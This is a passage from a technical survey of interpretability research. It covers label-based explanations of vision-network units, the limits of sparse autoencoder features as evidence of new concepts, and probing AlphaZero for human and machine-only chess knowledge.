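La Rosa and Gilpin first checked whether the model's masks could replace human annotations. They explained the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, using ADE20K pictures and the same 150 concepts for both methods. With CAT-Seg, their main segmentation model, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for the human annotations. In the other four ranges, the two averages differed by less than 0.01. (The main results table gives CAT-Seg a score of 0.130 in the middle range, but that row repeats the one for the range below. The appendix gives 0.105.)

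Four other segmentation models scored between 0.064 and 0.082 for the strongest activations. Changing the source of the labels therefore changes the average remainder little, which suggests that careless human annotation isn't its main cause. This evidence is indirect because segmentation models also learn from human annotations and may reproduce some of the annotators' habits.

The bird network, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in the layer studied, is a better test of what the method adds. La Rosa and Gilpin wrote seven lists of concepts for it, covering species, colours, bird shapes, parts, coloured parts, shapes of parts and patterns on parts, and added the ADE20K concepts as an eighth. They compared the result with two alternatives. One used human annotations of ADE20K scenes. The other used bird photographs segmented by a closed-vocabulary model, which can recognise only the categories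 in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the averages for the strongest activations.

| Pictures and labels | IoU | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, human annotations | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Bird photographs, closed vocabulary | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| Bird photographs, open vocabulary | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

The closed vocabulary includes "bird" but no species. Its formulas cover two thirds of the units' firing, but the units fire on only 3 percent of the area the formulas cover, because the units respond to particular birds or parts of birds. The open vocabulary has more specific words and the best IoU.

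People also judged its labels more relevant. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the concepts in a formula were relevant to the network's task. The average rating was 4.30 for the open-vocabulary formulas, 2.59 for the closed-vocabulary formulas, and 1.51 for the formulas based on everyday scenes.

Still, the open-vocabulary formulas leave about four fifths of the strongest firing uncovered, even with suitable pictures and words chosen for birds.

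### What happens with a longer list of labels?

ADE20K has a short list of 150 labels and an extended list of 847. La Rosa and Gilpin used both to explain the place-recognition network, so we can see what the nearly 700 extra labels do. The table compares the averages for formulas based on human annotations, from the weakest range of activation (1) to the strongest (5). The short-list figures cover all 512 units, while the extended-list figures cover a random 50.

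| Range | IoU, 150 labels | IoU, 847 labels | Coverage, 150 → 847 | Accuracy, 150 → 847 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.218 | 0.352 → 0.350 | 0.369 → 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.322 → 0.320 | 0.184 → 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.148 → 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.226 → 0.219 | 0.139 → 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.183 → 0.196 | 0.137 → 0.242 |

The extra labels made a difference only for the strongest activations, where the IoU rose by 40 percent. Because the IoU was so low to begin with, this increase closed only 3 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

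Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, the share of the formula's area on which the units fire, which rose from 14 to 24 percent. The uncovered share of the firing fell only from 82 to 80 percent. So the longer list supplied narrower labels for things the short list already covered roughly, but it explained little of the firing that the short list had missed. With CAT-Seg's masks, accuracy also rose, from 0.139 to 0.236, while coverage fell slightly.

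The sample has only 50 units and scores vary a lot between them, so the true gain could be well above or below 0.028. Formulas were also limited to three labels. Each narrow label covers less area, so more labels may be needed to cover the same amount of firing. With longer formulas, the extended list might have raised coverage as well.

One bird unit shows how a three-label limit can exclude labels that fit. When La Rosa and Gilpin gave the search all the lists, it returned the three-label formula with the highest score. When they restricted it to whole-bird concepts, it found species and colours, and when they restricted it to parts, it found specific parts of those birds. The unit responds to all of these, but three labels aren't enough to list them, and everything the best formula leaves out here was already in the vocabulary.

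### Where human and model labels disagree

Human annotations and CAT-Seg's masks give similar scores but often different formulas. The two sets of formulas shared 86 percent of their labels in the weakest range of activation, then 91, 82, 70 and 56 percent in successively stronger ranges. La Rosa and Gilpin examined the disagreements in the strongest range to find out whether the concept list caused them.

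Explanations based on human annotations and those based on a segmentation model's masks disagreed for several reasons. Some disagreements came from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In another case, the annotations led to "CD player" and the masks to "video player", probably for the same sort of object. For a third unit, the two methods produced unrelated concepts, but the images behind both shared a very similar visual pattern that wasn't on the list of concepts. This case resembles the vertical-rails unit, with each method producing a different substitute for the missing concept.

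To measure how common these cases were, they used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, such as "cat" to "animal". If two conflicting labels shared a meaningful broader concept, they replaced both with it and generated new masks. They excluded very general concepts, such as "object", and repeated the process until there were no more replacements to make. After three rounds, the list shrank from 150 concepts to 101. They also measured how often conflicting concepts appeared together in the pictures that activated the explanation.

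| Relation between the conflicting labels | Reported share |
|---|---|
| A meaningful broader concept in WordNet covers both | 4% |
| They occur together in more than 75% of the pictures | 8% |
| They occur together in more than 50% of the pictures | 17% |
| They rarely or never occur together | 19% |

La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows, 12 percent in total, to granularity, meaning that the two methods divide the same scene into coarser or finer concepts, for example "traffic light" and "road."

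La Rosa and Gilpin describe the 12 percent as a share of "the total concepts" but give no denominator for the 17 and 19 percent. All four figures add up to 48 percent, but only 44 percent of the labels in the strongest range differ between the two methods. The last three figures, which break down the conflicting labels by how often they occur together, add up to 44. The most likely reading is that every figure is a share of all the labels in the strongest range, and that the 4 percent overlaps with one of the other groups. If so, granularity explains about a quarter of the disagreements (12 out of 44).

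La Rosa and Gilpin think that in most of the rest, both methods struggle because the list lacks the right concept. That is plausible for the unit with the shared pattern, but a disagreement can have other causes. The optimal search showed that very different formulas can have almost the same IoU, so a slight change in the masks may change which formula scores highest.

Agreement doesn't mean a label is right, either, because both methods can choose the same label and leave most of the firing uncovered. The 19 percent therefore doesn't estimate how many units lack a label, and it is even weaker evidence of how many might have a new concept.

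### Adding the missing word

The most direct way to test whether a label is missing is to add it and see whether the fit improves. La Rosa and Gilpin start from the part of a formula on which the human and model annotations agree. They look at randomly selected pictures where the unit fires but this part is false, giving priority to those with large areas of firing. They compare these with pictures where the unit fires and one of the disputed labels applies. If the comparison suggests a familiar concept that the label list lacks, they add it and rerun the search.

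For one unit in the place-recognition network, the best formula was a single ADE20K label, "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093. Judging by the pictures, the unit seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20K had no label for either, so the search returned a label for the signs often found on them. When La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop", the new formula included the added concepts and had a higher IoU.

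At least part of this remainder came from a missing label, and adding an everyday word reduced it. The user can't force a label on the unit, because the search keeps a suggestion only if it improves the score. But the user chose the words after looking at the same pictures used to compute the score, so some of the gain could be luck. A gain on new pictures would be stronger evidence. The shop unit is also a single example, chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often adding a label works.

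If the remainder persists after someone adds a plausible word, the word may be wrong, or the segmentation model may have failed to find what it refers to. Suppose vertical rail covers 10 pixels and a unit fires on exactly those. If the model finds 5 of them and wrongly marks 5 other pixels as rail, the IoU of "vertical rail" is 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 1, even though the label is correct.

La Rosa and Gilpin describe several such weaknesses. Segmentation models usually place each concept in a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a cat", which suits objects better than patterns or abstract concepts. Changing the phrases made the masks worse. The models must also give every pixel a label, so they mislabel anything the list of labels doesn't cover, and generic entries such as "background" only partly solve this. Memory also limits the length of the list, which rules out using the 10,000 most common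 English words.

Adding a word can change the masks of other concepts. All the concepts on a list compete for the same pixels, so a new one may change how the model assigns pixels it was uncertain about. La Rosa and Gilpin saw no major changes to their explanations, but they recommend watching for them. These shifts could raise or lower a formula's score even if the unit doesn't respond to the new concept.

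The vertical-rails unit would be a hard case for the method. A user could add the label "vertical rails" in seconds, but patterns are among the things these models detect least reliably. If the label barely changed the score, that would not show that the unit detects something else, let alone something people have no concept of.

The method also depends on someone recognising what the unexplained pictures have in common. If that person sees no common theme, they can't add a label, so the remainder stays the same whether the pictures share something unfamiliar or nothing at all.

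## Do unlabelled sparse-autoencoder features stand for new concepts?

Every method described so far starts from a list of labels, so someone has to think of a concept before a unit can match it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list. It produces hundreds or thousands of features, and researchers look for their meanings afterwards. Many of these features match nothing that anyone has annotated. Such a feature could stand for a new concept or for a familiar one missing from the labels, or it could be a by-product of how the SAE divided up the activations.

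### Matching features with annotations

Researchers usually score the match between a feature and a label with F1, a close relative of IoU. It combines precision, which is activation coverage under another name, with recall, which is detection accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 ranks matches in the same order as IoU but gives higher numbers. An IoU of 1/3 is an F1 of 0.5.

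Klotz and colleagues started with each label and used F1 to look for features that matched it, the reverse of Mu and Andreas's search for labels that matched each unit. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the image embeddings of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. Their labels were 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and the 80 object categories annotated in COCO.

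For each label, they found the single feature with the highest F1 and also a group of up to three features joined by OR. The group search picks one feature, sets aside the labelled pictures that feature covers, and looks for the feature that best matches the remaining ones. It stops early if another feature wouldn't raise F1. Suppose ten pictures show horses. One feature fires on six of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.75. Another fires on three of the remaining horses and on one cow, so the two features joined by OR have an F1 of 0.9.

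Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. For one SAE, Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per group, and half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. So a feature that matches no label on its own may still be part of a labelled concept.

Joining features with OR can't recover every concept that is split across features, though. In Klotz and colleagues' example of "striped belly", the label applies only where the stripe feature and the belly feature both fire, so they would have to be joined with AND. Joining them with OR would also include striped wings and plain bellies, so the method would probably leave both features unmatched.

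A good match can also mislead, so they tested the matches on edited pictures. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from plain to spotted, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After a classifier and people checked the edits, 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. The score for the bird pictures is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in the features matched to the removed attribute. If the edits switch the "spotted" features on in 60 percent of the pairs and the "plain" features off in 50 percent, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

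Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, well below trained ones. But a better match with the annotations didn't always mean a higher score. As TopK SAEs, a common type, grew to 2,048 features, their match with the bird labels improved, but their score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the larger SAEs' features evidently responded to things that accompany the labelled attribute rather than to the attribute itself. The feature matched to "sports ball", for example, fired most strongly on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

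The number of unlabelled features is weak evidence about new concepts, because the procedure limits how many features can receive a label. With 312 labels and at most three features for each, no more than 936 features can be labelled, so an SAE with 4,096 features must leave at least 3,160 (77 percent) unlabelled. With the 80 COCO labels, the minimum is 94 percent. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unlabelled features capture low-level or background properties of the pictures, but they leave the question open.

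### A protein feature and a gap in a database

Unlabelled features are most interesting in fields where people's knowledge is clearly incomplete, such as biology. InterPLM (Elana Simon and James Zou, 2024) applied SAEs to ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino-acid sequences of proteins, and compared the features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts curate by hand. These annotations mark, for example, which stretch of a protein binds a particular molecule.

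They adapted F1 for proteins by measuring precision over individual amino acids and recall over whole annotated regions, so a feature gets credit for a region even if it fires on only one crucial amino acid there. They counted a feature as matching a concept if this score was above 0.5.

Up to 2,548 of the 10,240 SAE features in a layer strongly matched an annotation, covering up to 143 concepts. Among the model's own neurons, at most 46 per layer did, covering up to 15 concepts. Even in the best layer, about three quarters of the SAE features had no strong match.

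One of the matched features led to a modest discovery. It fires on the Nudix box, a short pattern of amino acids found in a family of enzymes. It also fired strongly on a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no Nudix box. Another database, InterPro, did list one there, so the feature had correctly detected a Nudix box that was missing from the Swiss-Prot entry.

The error in this case was in a single annotation. Biologists already had the concept, and Swiss-Prot already used the label for other proteins. Under a score such as F1, the correct firing would still count as a false positive, so such gaps make a feature seem to match a known concept less well than it does. The case is good evidence that a feature can be more complete than the data used to judge it, but it doesn't involve a new concept.

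Simon and Zou asked a language model to describe the features that had no match in Swiss-Prot, and many of the descriptions predicted where the feature would fire on other proteins. This is a reason to suspect that Swiss-Prot is missing labels rather than that the concepts are new, since a description that works must use concepts we already have.

In 2025, researchers described a similar case in Evo 2, a genome model trained on DNA from all branches of life. One of its SAE features fires on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, and on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. Scrambling the spacers stopped the firing, but scrambling the repeated sequences between them did not. This suggests that the feature tracks viral origin rather than the general layout of a CRISPR region. However, biologists already knew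 where spacers come from, and the test changed only the model's input. Laboratory experiments on features with no known counterpart still seem to be rare.

### Splitting and absorption

An unlabelled feature may fire on an odd set of inputs because of the SAE's size. In feature splitting, a small SAE has one feature for a broad concept, while a larger SAE has several narrower ones. Feature absorption is harder to spot. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues studied features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. One fired on words that begin with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead.

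Absorption happens because SAE training penalises or limits the number of active features. The word "short" could activate both its own feature and a general "begins with s" feature, but the SAE can use fewer features by adding the "begins with s" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general one off. The SAE still rebuilds the activation correctly, but the general feature doesn't activate on "short".

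In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) followed a feature for the letter "a" through SAEs of increasing size. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the feature fired on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
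| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, the "a" feature misses most inputs that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as". Separate features cover 78 to 89 percent of each of those groups. A search for a logical explanation using only this SAE would produce something like "begins with a, AND NOT ab, AND NOT ap, AND NOT as". This category is "begins with a" minus three groups that other features in the same SAE mostly cover, but it could be mistaken for a new concept because it has no common name.

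The return of the full "a" feature in the largest SAE is relevant to a disagreement about whether absorption can be cured. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wasn't enough. Peng and colleagues argue that it is enough if the SAE is large and training allows each input the right number of active features. When they let their smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest ones, the dip in the middle disappeared, so tight limits on active features were probably its main cause. They saw the same overall trend for place names and biological species, where both broad and narrow categories were easiest to find in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features. That is encouraging, but the boundaries of letters, places and species are known in advance, and nobody can tell which pieces are missing from a feature that has no label.

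A general feature can also be partly absorbed by a more specific one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) paired general features with more specific ones in SAEs trained on vision models. For example, when a "tennis racket" feature is active, a "tennis" feature should be too. In many pairs both features were active, but the general one tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reduced full absorption but not partial absorption.

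Partial absorption would hardly change a logical explanation, because the general feature still fires, but it would make a linear explanation misleading. If the "tennis" feature has an activation of 5 on a tennis court and 2 on a court with a racket, a weighted sum needs a negative weight for rackets, which wrongly implies that rackets are evidence against tennis.

Grandien and colleagues also found a feature that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. If a formula listed those labels, the feature would look polysemantic, or as if it tracked a visual resemblance that people had missed. The three share the English word "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so it gives similar embeddings to pictures described by the same word.

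### Features that change between training runs

If a feature corresponds to something in the network, a second SAE trained on the same network should find it too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on the same data from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With 131,072 features per SAE, only about 30 percent appeared in both.

Some of the other 70 percent may be real features that by chance appeared in only one of the runs. But an unlabelled feature that appears in a single run is weak evidence of a new concept, because the training procedure alone could have produced it.

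Tests on artificial data show that SAEs can fail badly at recovering the true features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 768-dimensional activations, each combining about 60 directions from a known set, and checked whether SAEs could recover the set. With 3,072 directions, the features of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288, the average was 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.13 expected from random directions. This second SAE still accounted for 40 percent of the variance in the activations, so an SAE can partly reconstruct activations using features that barely resemble the true ones.

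Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder, the step that computes all the feature activations at once. Their alternative, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem for each input to find the activations that best reconstruct it. ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

On real networks, ConSDL's features had an average similarity of 0.84 across runs, about 18 percent above the average for six kinds of SAE. In one dictionary of 12,288 CLIP features, about 9,000 had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE. The networks were small by current standards, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

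Agreement across runs is still only indirect evidence. It correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions on artificial data (r = 0.90), but two runs of one method can repeat the same mistake. For example, the "a" feature with three pieces missing might well reappear every time someone trains an SAE of that size.

Peng and colleagues interpret the instability more optimistically. They assume that a network builds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, the "atomic" features. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller set that describes the activations exactly would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

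They also prove that an SAE too small to hold the full set of features will recover the ones most common in its training data. So two SAEs can differ a great deal and still both be partly right, because they recovered different parts of the same set.

The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes, or with different training data, should share many features. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, the shared percentage was at most 15 and usually close to zero.

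These results make it hard to dismiss SAE features in general as accidents of training, but they are less helpful for judging unlabelled features, for three reasons.

The criterion for a match is loose. Peng and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. At that threshold, as little as about half of one direction's squared length can lie along the other. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a feature for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary had similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 to six features in a larger one, which responded to fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies, among other things. A threshold of 0.7 could count the retriever feature as preserved even though it had split.

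The theory's guarantees are also strongest for common features, which were the most likely to persist in the experiments. But a concept that people have overlooked may well be rare. The 70 percent figure comes from SAEs with only 4,096 features, which hold the most common ones, so it doesn't measure how stable the rare features in the largest SAEs are.

Finally, the overlap between different networks is smaller. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models have 131,072 features each, and about 11,000 of these (roughly 8 percent) had activations that matched well across the two. Most of the examples that Peng and colleagues list have ordinary names, such as "mechanical bearings" and "trade tariffs and protectionism". An unlabelled feature found in both networks would be a better candidate for a new concept than one found in a single network, because two models would have learned it independently.

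### Features made of other features

Even a stable feature may be a compound of other features. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training one SAE on the feature directions of another. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that no single size of SAE gives the basic units of a network.

Peng and colleagues also found compounds, which they call molecules. One feature in an SAE with 4,096 features fired on texts about mathematical transforms, data transformation, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They could write its direction as a sum of features from the SAE with 131,072 features, most of which had a clearer theme. The topics share a string of letters and a loose idea of change, but a user of the small SAE who had no label for the feature might have searched for a deeper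 link between films and electrical equipment.

It is less certain whether the breakdown ever ends. Peng and colleagues use the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the atomic ones, which assumes that those features don't break down further. Leask and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about that assumption, since the Einstein feature had a clear theme and could still be broken down.

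A concept made of familiar parts can still be new, because people may know every part without having combined them, as with the body mass index. But the combination must do more than reduce the capacity the SAE needs. If two things often appear together in the training data, a small SAE uses less capacity by representing both with one direction than with two. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning and invents a single word for the pair. The word is new and reflects what is on that person's street, but the person hasn't discovered much about trees.

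Some concepts are also spread across several features because they form a continuous range. An SAE may divide colours, for example, among many features, none of which exactly matches an ordinary colour word. Peng and colleagues found that small sets of features could recover such ranges for colours and dates. Explaining one of these features alone would leave a remainder, but explaining them as a group would not.

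### Features without a meaning to find

A feature can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They scored the features with an automated pipeline, in which a language model describes each feature and the description is tested on new text. The scores were similar to those for features from trained models.

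This is probably because text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. A random network still turns similar inputs into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one word or a few related ones. A convincing description therefore shows that a feature follows some pattern in the data, but not that the network learned or uses that pattern.

The untrained baseline of Klotz and colleagues doesn't remove this worry, because it pairs an untrained SAE with a trained vision model. Heap and colleagues instead trained SAEs on an untrained model. Researchers need both comparisons to find out whether an unlabelled feature reflects something a network has learned.

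Other features may affect the model's computation in ways that no concept describes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined features using only the language models' weights, without running any text. To find the words that each feature makes more likely, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next word or word fragment. They counted a feature as having a word-level meaning if its top ten words had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few words. One such feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

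On average, 24 percent of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B passed. To check that the passing features do what their weights suggest, Liu and Deng switched off 100 of them in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88 to 100 percent of the comparisons, switching off a passing feature changed the score of its top word more than switching off a comparable failing feature did.

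The percentages shouldn't be taken as a count of meaningful features, because Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer, and a different cut-off would have given a different share. The result also depends on the layer. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any features passed the test for words they promote, but many passed a similar test for words they recognise. In the late layers, the pattern was reversed. A feature for something broad, such as sarcasm, might fail both tests because no small group of words goes with it.

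Still, some unlabelled features may have no concept behind them. For instance, a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to without standing for anything in the text. Every label would fit its firing badly, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't help.

### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's error, or dark matter, is the part of the activations that its features don't reconstruct, so it isn't part of any feature's remainder. Choi and colleagues' dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M explained 93 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving an error of 7 percent. That error would be the same whether people could name all of the dictionary's features or none. An SAE with ten perfectly labelled features could still miss most of what the network represents.

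In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same text as smaller ones. The error is therefore far from random noise. The researchers' tests suggested that the unpredictable half contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable half, and that some of it may come from the SAE itself.

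A new concept could therefore be present in a network and have no feature at all. Such losses are common for known concepts, and there is no reason to think that unfamiliar ones fare better. Klotz and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each label directly from the full embedding, and these did much better than any group of SAE features. The embedding contained the information about bird attributes, but the SAE hadn't gathered it into a few features.

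### Are SAEs suited to finding the unknown?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that SAEs have disappointed in several large tests but argue that these were the wrong tests. (Kenny Peng is also the lead author of the work on atomic features.) In one test with 113 tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, simple methods beat SAEs at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it.

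In all these tasks, someone specifies the concept first. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Researchers can't train a classifier for a concept nobody has thought of, but an SAE supplies thousands of candidates.

Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts and selects the features that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks. A language model then describes how texts on which a feature is strong differ from texts on which it is weak. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and people rated them as more helpful.

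One strength of this procedure is that it doesn't rely on the SAE being accurate. Once researchers have described the feature, they can use the description to relabel the texts and check whether the prediction holds. If absorption has kept the feature from firing on some texts that fit the description, the new labels will include them. Even a feature that appears in only one training run can lead researchers to a true hypothesis.

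But Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. In their example, everyone understands "surprise", but a researcher might not have expected it to predict clicks. The researcher learns a new fact about a familiar concept. Under the definition used for compositional explanations, "surprise" isn't a new concept, and if a vocabulary had lacked it, it would have been a missing label.

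The procedure is also biased against concepts that are new in the stronger sense, because each feature needs a description in ordinary language that whoever relabels the texts can apply. If a feature follows a pattern that has no name, the language model will probably describe it as the nearest familiar idea, and the check then tests that idea. If the idea fails, the researchers drop the hypothesis and miss the unfamiliar pattern. If it passes, they have confirmed something true that isn't quite what the feature detects.

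The examples from biology have the same limits. Peng and colleagues cite work by Etowah Adams and others, who found that some features in protein models predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. These features yield hypotheses, possibly new to biologists, about how a protein's sequence determines its behaviour. But each feature behind a new hypothesis could be either a new concept or a known structure in an unexpected role, and this has to be settled case by case.

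The hypothesis method could be used to look for new concepts by recording how much better a feature predicts the outcome than its description does when people apply that description to the texts. The method doesn't normally use this difference. If a feature described as "surprise" predicts clicks much better than the description does, the description leaves out something that matters to readers. The difference might come from a clumsy description or from several ideas mixed into one feature, so it would only suggest where to look.

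## Has this approach found knowledge that people lacked? The case of AlphaZero

A description in ordinary words tends to replace an unfamiliar pattern with the nearest familiar idea. One way to avoid this is to show people examples instead. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became stronger than any human player.

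Chess suits this question because people have studied the game for centuries and written down what they know, which leaves a large body of human knowledge to compare with AlphaZero's. Checking whether an idea works is also easier in chess than in science or medicine.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and produces a value, which predicts the result of the game, and a policy, which gives each possible move a probability. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations before the program chooses a move.

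### Human concepts inside the network

It makes sense to check how many familiar concepts the network has before looking for unfamiliar ones. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function has separate terms for things like mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins.

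The researchers took positions from 100,000 games in a large chess archive and recorded the network's activations on each. For every concept and layer, they trained a probe, a sparse weighted sum of activations that predicts the concept's value. They tested the probes on positions not used to train them and repeated the procedure at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

Many of the probes worked well. From about the tenth layer on, they explained more than 75 percent of the variance in Stockfish's total score for a position. They also predicted quite accurately whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or faced a threat of checkmate. For many concepts, probes predicted better from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant.

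The exceptions included concepts about pawns, which were often hard to predict, and a few concepts that could hardly be predicted at all. Accuracy for threats and for the imbalance of material (the pieces each side has left) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover.

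An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network has the concept itself, since the probe may rely on something correlated with the concept. Still, the results are good evidence that a program trained without human data ends up with much of the information in human chess concepts.

### Why a probe's error is not the network's remainder

A probe predicts a human concept from the network. Its error therefore measures how much of that concept the probe couldn't recover, not how much of the network's behaviour human concepts can't explain.

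Suppose a network's value output is the sum of two internal numbers. One is the material balance, and the other tracks something nobody has thought of. A probe can recover the material balance with zero error, but if the two numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the material balance explains only half of the variance in the output.

People may also care about a feature of a position that the network does not represent. A probe for that feature will fail, but the failure does not leave anything in the network unexplained.

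To find what human concepts leave unexplained in a network, we have to predict the network from those concepts. McGrath and colleagues also did this, predicting AlphaZero's value estimate with a weighted sum of concepts. The concepts were Stockfish's main evaluation terms and differences in piece counts, and they tracked the weights during training. Material was the main predictor early on, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

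The part of the value that such a sum fails to predict is the same kind of remainder as in a linear explanation of a unit. It has the same mundane causes, such as interactions between concepts (an exposed king matters more while the opponent still has a queen). Because the remainder concerns only the value, it wouldn't reveal a concept that affects which moves the network favours but not its estimate of the result.

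### A pattern in the errors

A probe's errors can give clues about what is unexplained in the network, though they don't measure it. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest squared errors. These were the top 0.05 percent, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

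This follows from how the two programs search. When players are exchanging pieces, Stockfish searches deeper, so its evaluation function doesn't need to score a position where White has lost a queen and is about to take Black's. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The probe apparently detected this in the activations and scored the position better for White than Stockfish did.

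The errors were therefore partly systematic. The researchers didn't pick a favourable case, since this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that they tried. But the pattern behind the errors was already familiar, and "can capture the opponent's queen" was on their list of concepts. A pattern in the errors shows that there is something to explain, but not that people lack a concept for it.

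### Searching for machine-only knowledge

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach it to them. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025. Most interpretability research studies the overlap between machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H), written M∩H. Schut and colleagues looked for the machine knowledge that people don't have, M−H.

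Their definition of machine-only knowledge is broad. They give three reasons why a program might outplay people: it may calculate more, it may reason in new ways with knowledge that people already have, or it may have knowledge that people lack. They exclude the first and count the other two as "superhuman knowledge", so an unusual use of familiar chess ideas can qualify.

Their search assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To decide which layers to search, they fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and a set of positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then compared the rank of the two sets' activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations.

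| Positions from | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a clearly higher rank than human games in layers 19 and 23, so the search focused on those layers. In layer 19 the difference is 412, about 5 percent, so at least 412 independent directions occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones.

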